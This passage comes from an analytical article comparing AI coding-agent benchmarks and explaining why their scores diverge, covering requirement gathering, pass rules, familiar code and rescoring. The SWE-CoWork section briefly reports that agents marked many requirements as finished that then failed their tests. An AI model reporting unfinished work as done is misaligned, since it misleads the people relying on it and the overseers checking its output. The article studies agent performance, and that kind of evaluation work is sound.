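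More time alone would probably not fix most of these failures, because the agents weren't using the time they had. Telling agents to compare their results with an independent standard might help more, but *Multi-step SWE* didn't test that. The successful agents that made such comparisons may also have done better work in general.

### Requirements held by colleagues

In the benchmarks above, the agent is given the whole request. In SWE-CoWork, which a team led by Xinping Lei published in November 2026, it starts with only part of it. Faisal (2026) describes the set-up in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*. The agent works in a simulated software company on 101 assignments, each from a different repository. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold pieces of the requirements, some of which conflict. In the web shop example, only someone in marketing might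 know about the newsletter list.

Opus 5.5 and Astra did best. They passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments (eight at most).

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to a colleague who could help, but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held, apparently because it asked them too little. Agents also often failed to meet the requirements they did learn of, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests.

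Lei's team also gave Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The models' test scores rose by about 16 points, but they didn't complete more assignments. According to Faisal, the paper concludes that the bottleneck is the whole process of gathering and reconciling requirements, building the change and checking it, rather than any single missing fact.

The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems. If each assignment had 20 independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% would lift the completion rate to only about 1%. Missing information could therefore be a serious problem, though the experiment shows it wasn't the only one.

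Faisal also reports results from Stripe, which tested coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. The agents scored 78.1% on average and passed every required check in 29.4% of attempts. Those figures are close to Astra's 69.9% and 26.4%, though Stripe's tasks involve a specific product with public documentation.

### Astra's results from 88% to 7%

Astra did much better on some other benchmarks. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build a whole repository from scratch, Astra running in Codex earned full marks on 15 of 17 tasks and at least 96% on the other two. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a game development benchmark, it completed 26 of 47 tasks. It scored 84.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best score in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* was 89.4%, by Opus 5.5.

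| Test | What the agent does | Full completion by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| *Zero2Repo* | Builds repositories from scratch | 88% |
| SWE-bench Verified, from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* | Fixes reported problems in public projects | 84.4% |
| *GameSWE* | Repairs and writes mods without the game | 61.0% |
| SWE-GPU-Bench, from Chen and colleagues | Changes software for graphics processors | 58.3% |
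| *GameASG-Bench* | Builds software for games | 55.3% |
| sudo L7, from Heiner and colleagues | Handles vague requests, mostly in private code | 31.1% |
| Alibaba-led study | Makes complex changes to software | 26.4% |
| SWE-CoWork, from Faisal | Gathers requirements from colleagues | under 8% |
| *Multi-step SWE*, from Zeng and colleagues | Carries out a chain of requests | 6.9% |

The length of the work explains some of this spread. In *GameSWE*, Astra completed 71% of the repairs, which typically change 54 lines, and 44% of the new mods, which typically add about 380. But Astra nearly always finished the whole repositories in *Zero2Repo*, which are more work than either. A long task can be manageable if the request is clear and no existing code gets in the way.

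The source of the tasks can matter more than their length. In *PersonaCodeBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 57.1% of the tasks from DeepSWE, where a typical solution changes about 700 lines, but only 31.6% of those from SWE-bench-Live, which consists of problem reports like those in SWE-bench.

Missing information lowers scores in SWE-CoWork and probably in sudo L7, but Astra can also score low when it has the information it needs. Every request in *Multi-step SWE* provides or cites the material that defines correct behaviour, and two experienced engineers checked that the tests agreed with that material. Astra still got its lowest score there. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Astra finished more tasks when it learned the requirements in stages than when it had them all at once.

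### The effect of the pass rule

Useful work can fail under a strict pass rule. A company might be happy with code that runs three times faster, even if an expert could have made it run four times faster. But for the speed tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent has to beat the reference solution's speed-up at every step without changing the software's output. Astra's output was correct in 91.4% of those steps, and in half of the correct ones it made the code at least 3.6 times faster, but only 5.6% of its attempts solved the whole task. Across all models, 88.2% of the failed speed steps had correct output but were too slow.

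An agent can also do good partial work and still fail a task that has a long list of checks. In *GameASG-Bench*, Astra passed an average of 93.2% of the second-level checks but failed 21 of the 47 tasks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded newer models by hand against the standard it expects of its own staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but no model met that standard on any task. The 65% average is close to the September version's 69.9% in the Alibaba-led study, but the tasks and grading differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the model improved.

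Pass rules can also hide differences between models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored published results from eight benchmarks. One was ALE-Bench, whose tasks are programming-contest problems with a numerical score. The top ten agents had different contest scores, but tied when graded only against the median human contestant. Nearly half the attempts had beaten that contestant, and the rule gave them no credit for it.

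### The effect of familiar code

Astra scored 84.4% on SWE-bench Verified but 26.4% in the Alibaba-led study. The leaked answers to SWE-bench Verified probably don't explain the whole gap, because its tasks are also much smaller than those in most of the newer tests.

*GameSWE* offers a somewhat better comparison, because its builders tried to make the tasks equally hard across games. Astra completed all five of the new Minecraft mods and none of the ten new Palworld mods. Minecraft has one of the oldest and largest modding communities, so models have probably trained on far more code for it. But only two of the seven models completed any Palworld task, and one of them was Qwen 3.8 27B, the weakest model in the study. Some feature of the Palworld tasks may have made other models fail even though they knew the game well enough.

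Tests on private code avoid the problem of leaked answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on ten tasks from companies' private codebases, covering work such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Fable 5.1, completed 38.8%. That is far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but more than twice Fable 5.1's rate in *Multi-step SWE*, whose tasks follow the history of public projects. Code in a model's training data can therefore still be very difficult to extend. The Real-SWE result is quite uncertain because there are only ten tasks, even though each model tried every task eight times.

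### Why there is no common scale

A score on one benchmark can't be converted into a score on another, because harder tests don't lower every model's score in a predictable way, as Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, replaced an earlier version of its benchmark with larger tasks and stricter grading. On average, the new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines.

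| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Astra was 3.3 points ahead of SWE-2 on the old version and 18.9 points ahead on the new one, so the first gap was a poor predictor of the second. Because the tasks and the grading changed together, the results don't show which caused the drop in scores.

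The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In GitHub's Copilot harness, they scored 83.6% and 87.2%, which put Opus 5 ahead. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. Dong and colleagues also found that neighbouring agents in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests, so the order of two close models means little.

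A strong model can also beat another by a large margin on one benchmark and lose by a large margin on a different one. Fable 5.1 succeeded in more than twice as many attempts as Astra in *Multi-step SWE*, mostly by making code faster, but in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* it averaged 46.5% against Astra's 63.7%. If both benchmarks measured the same ability at different levels of difficulty, the same model should have done better on both.
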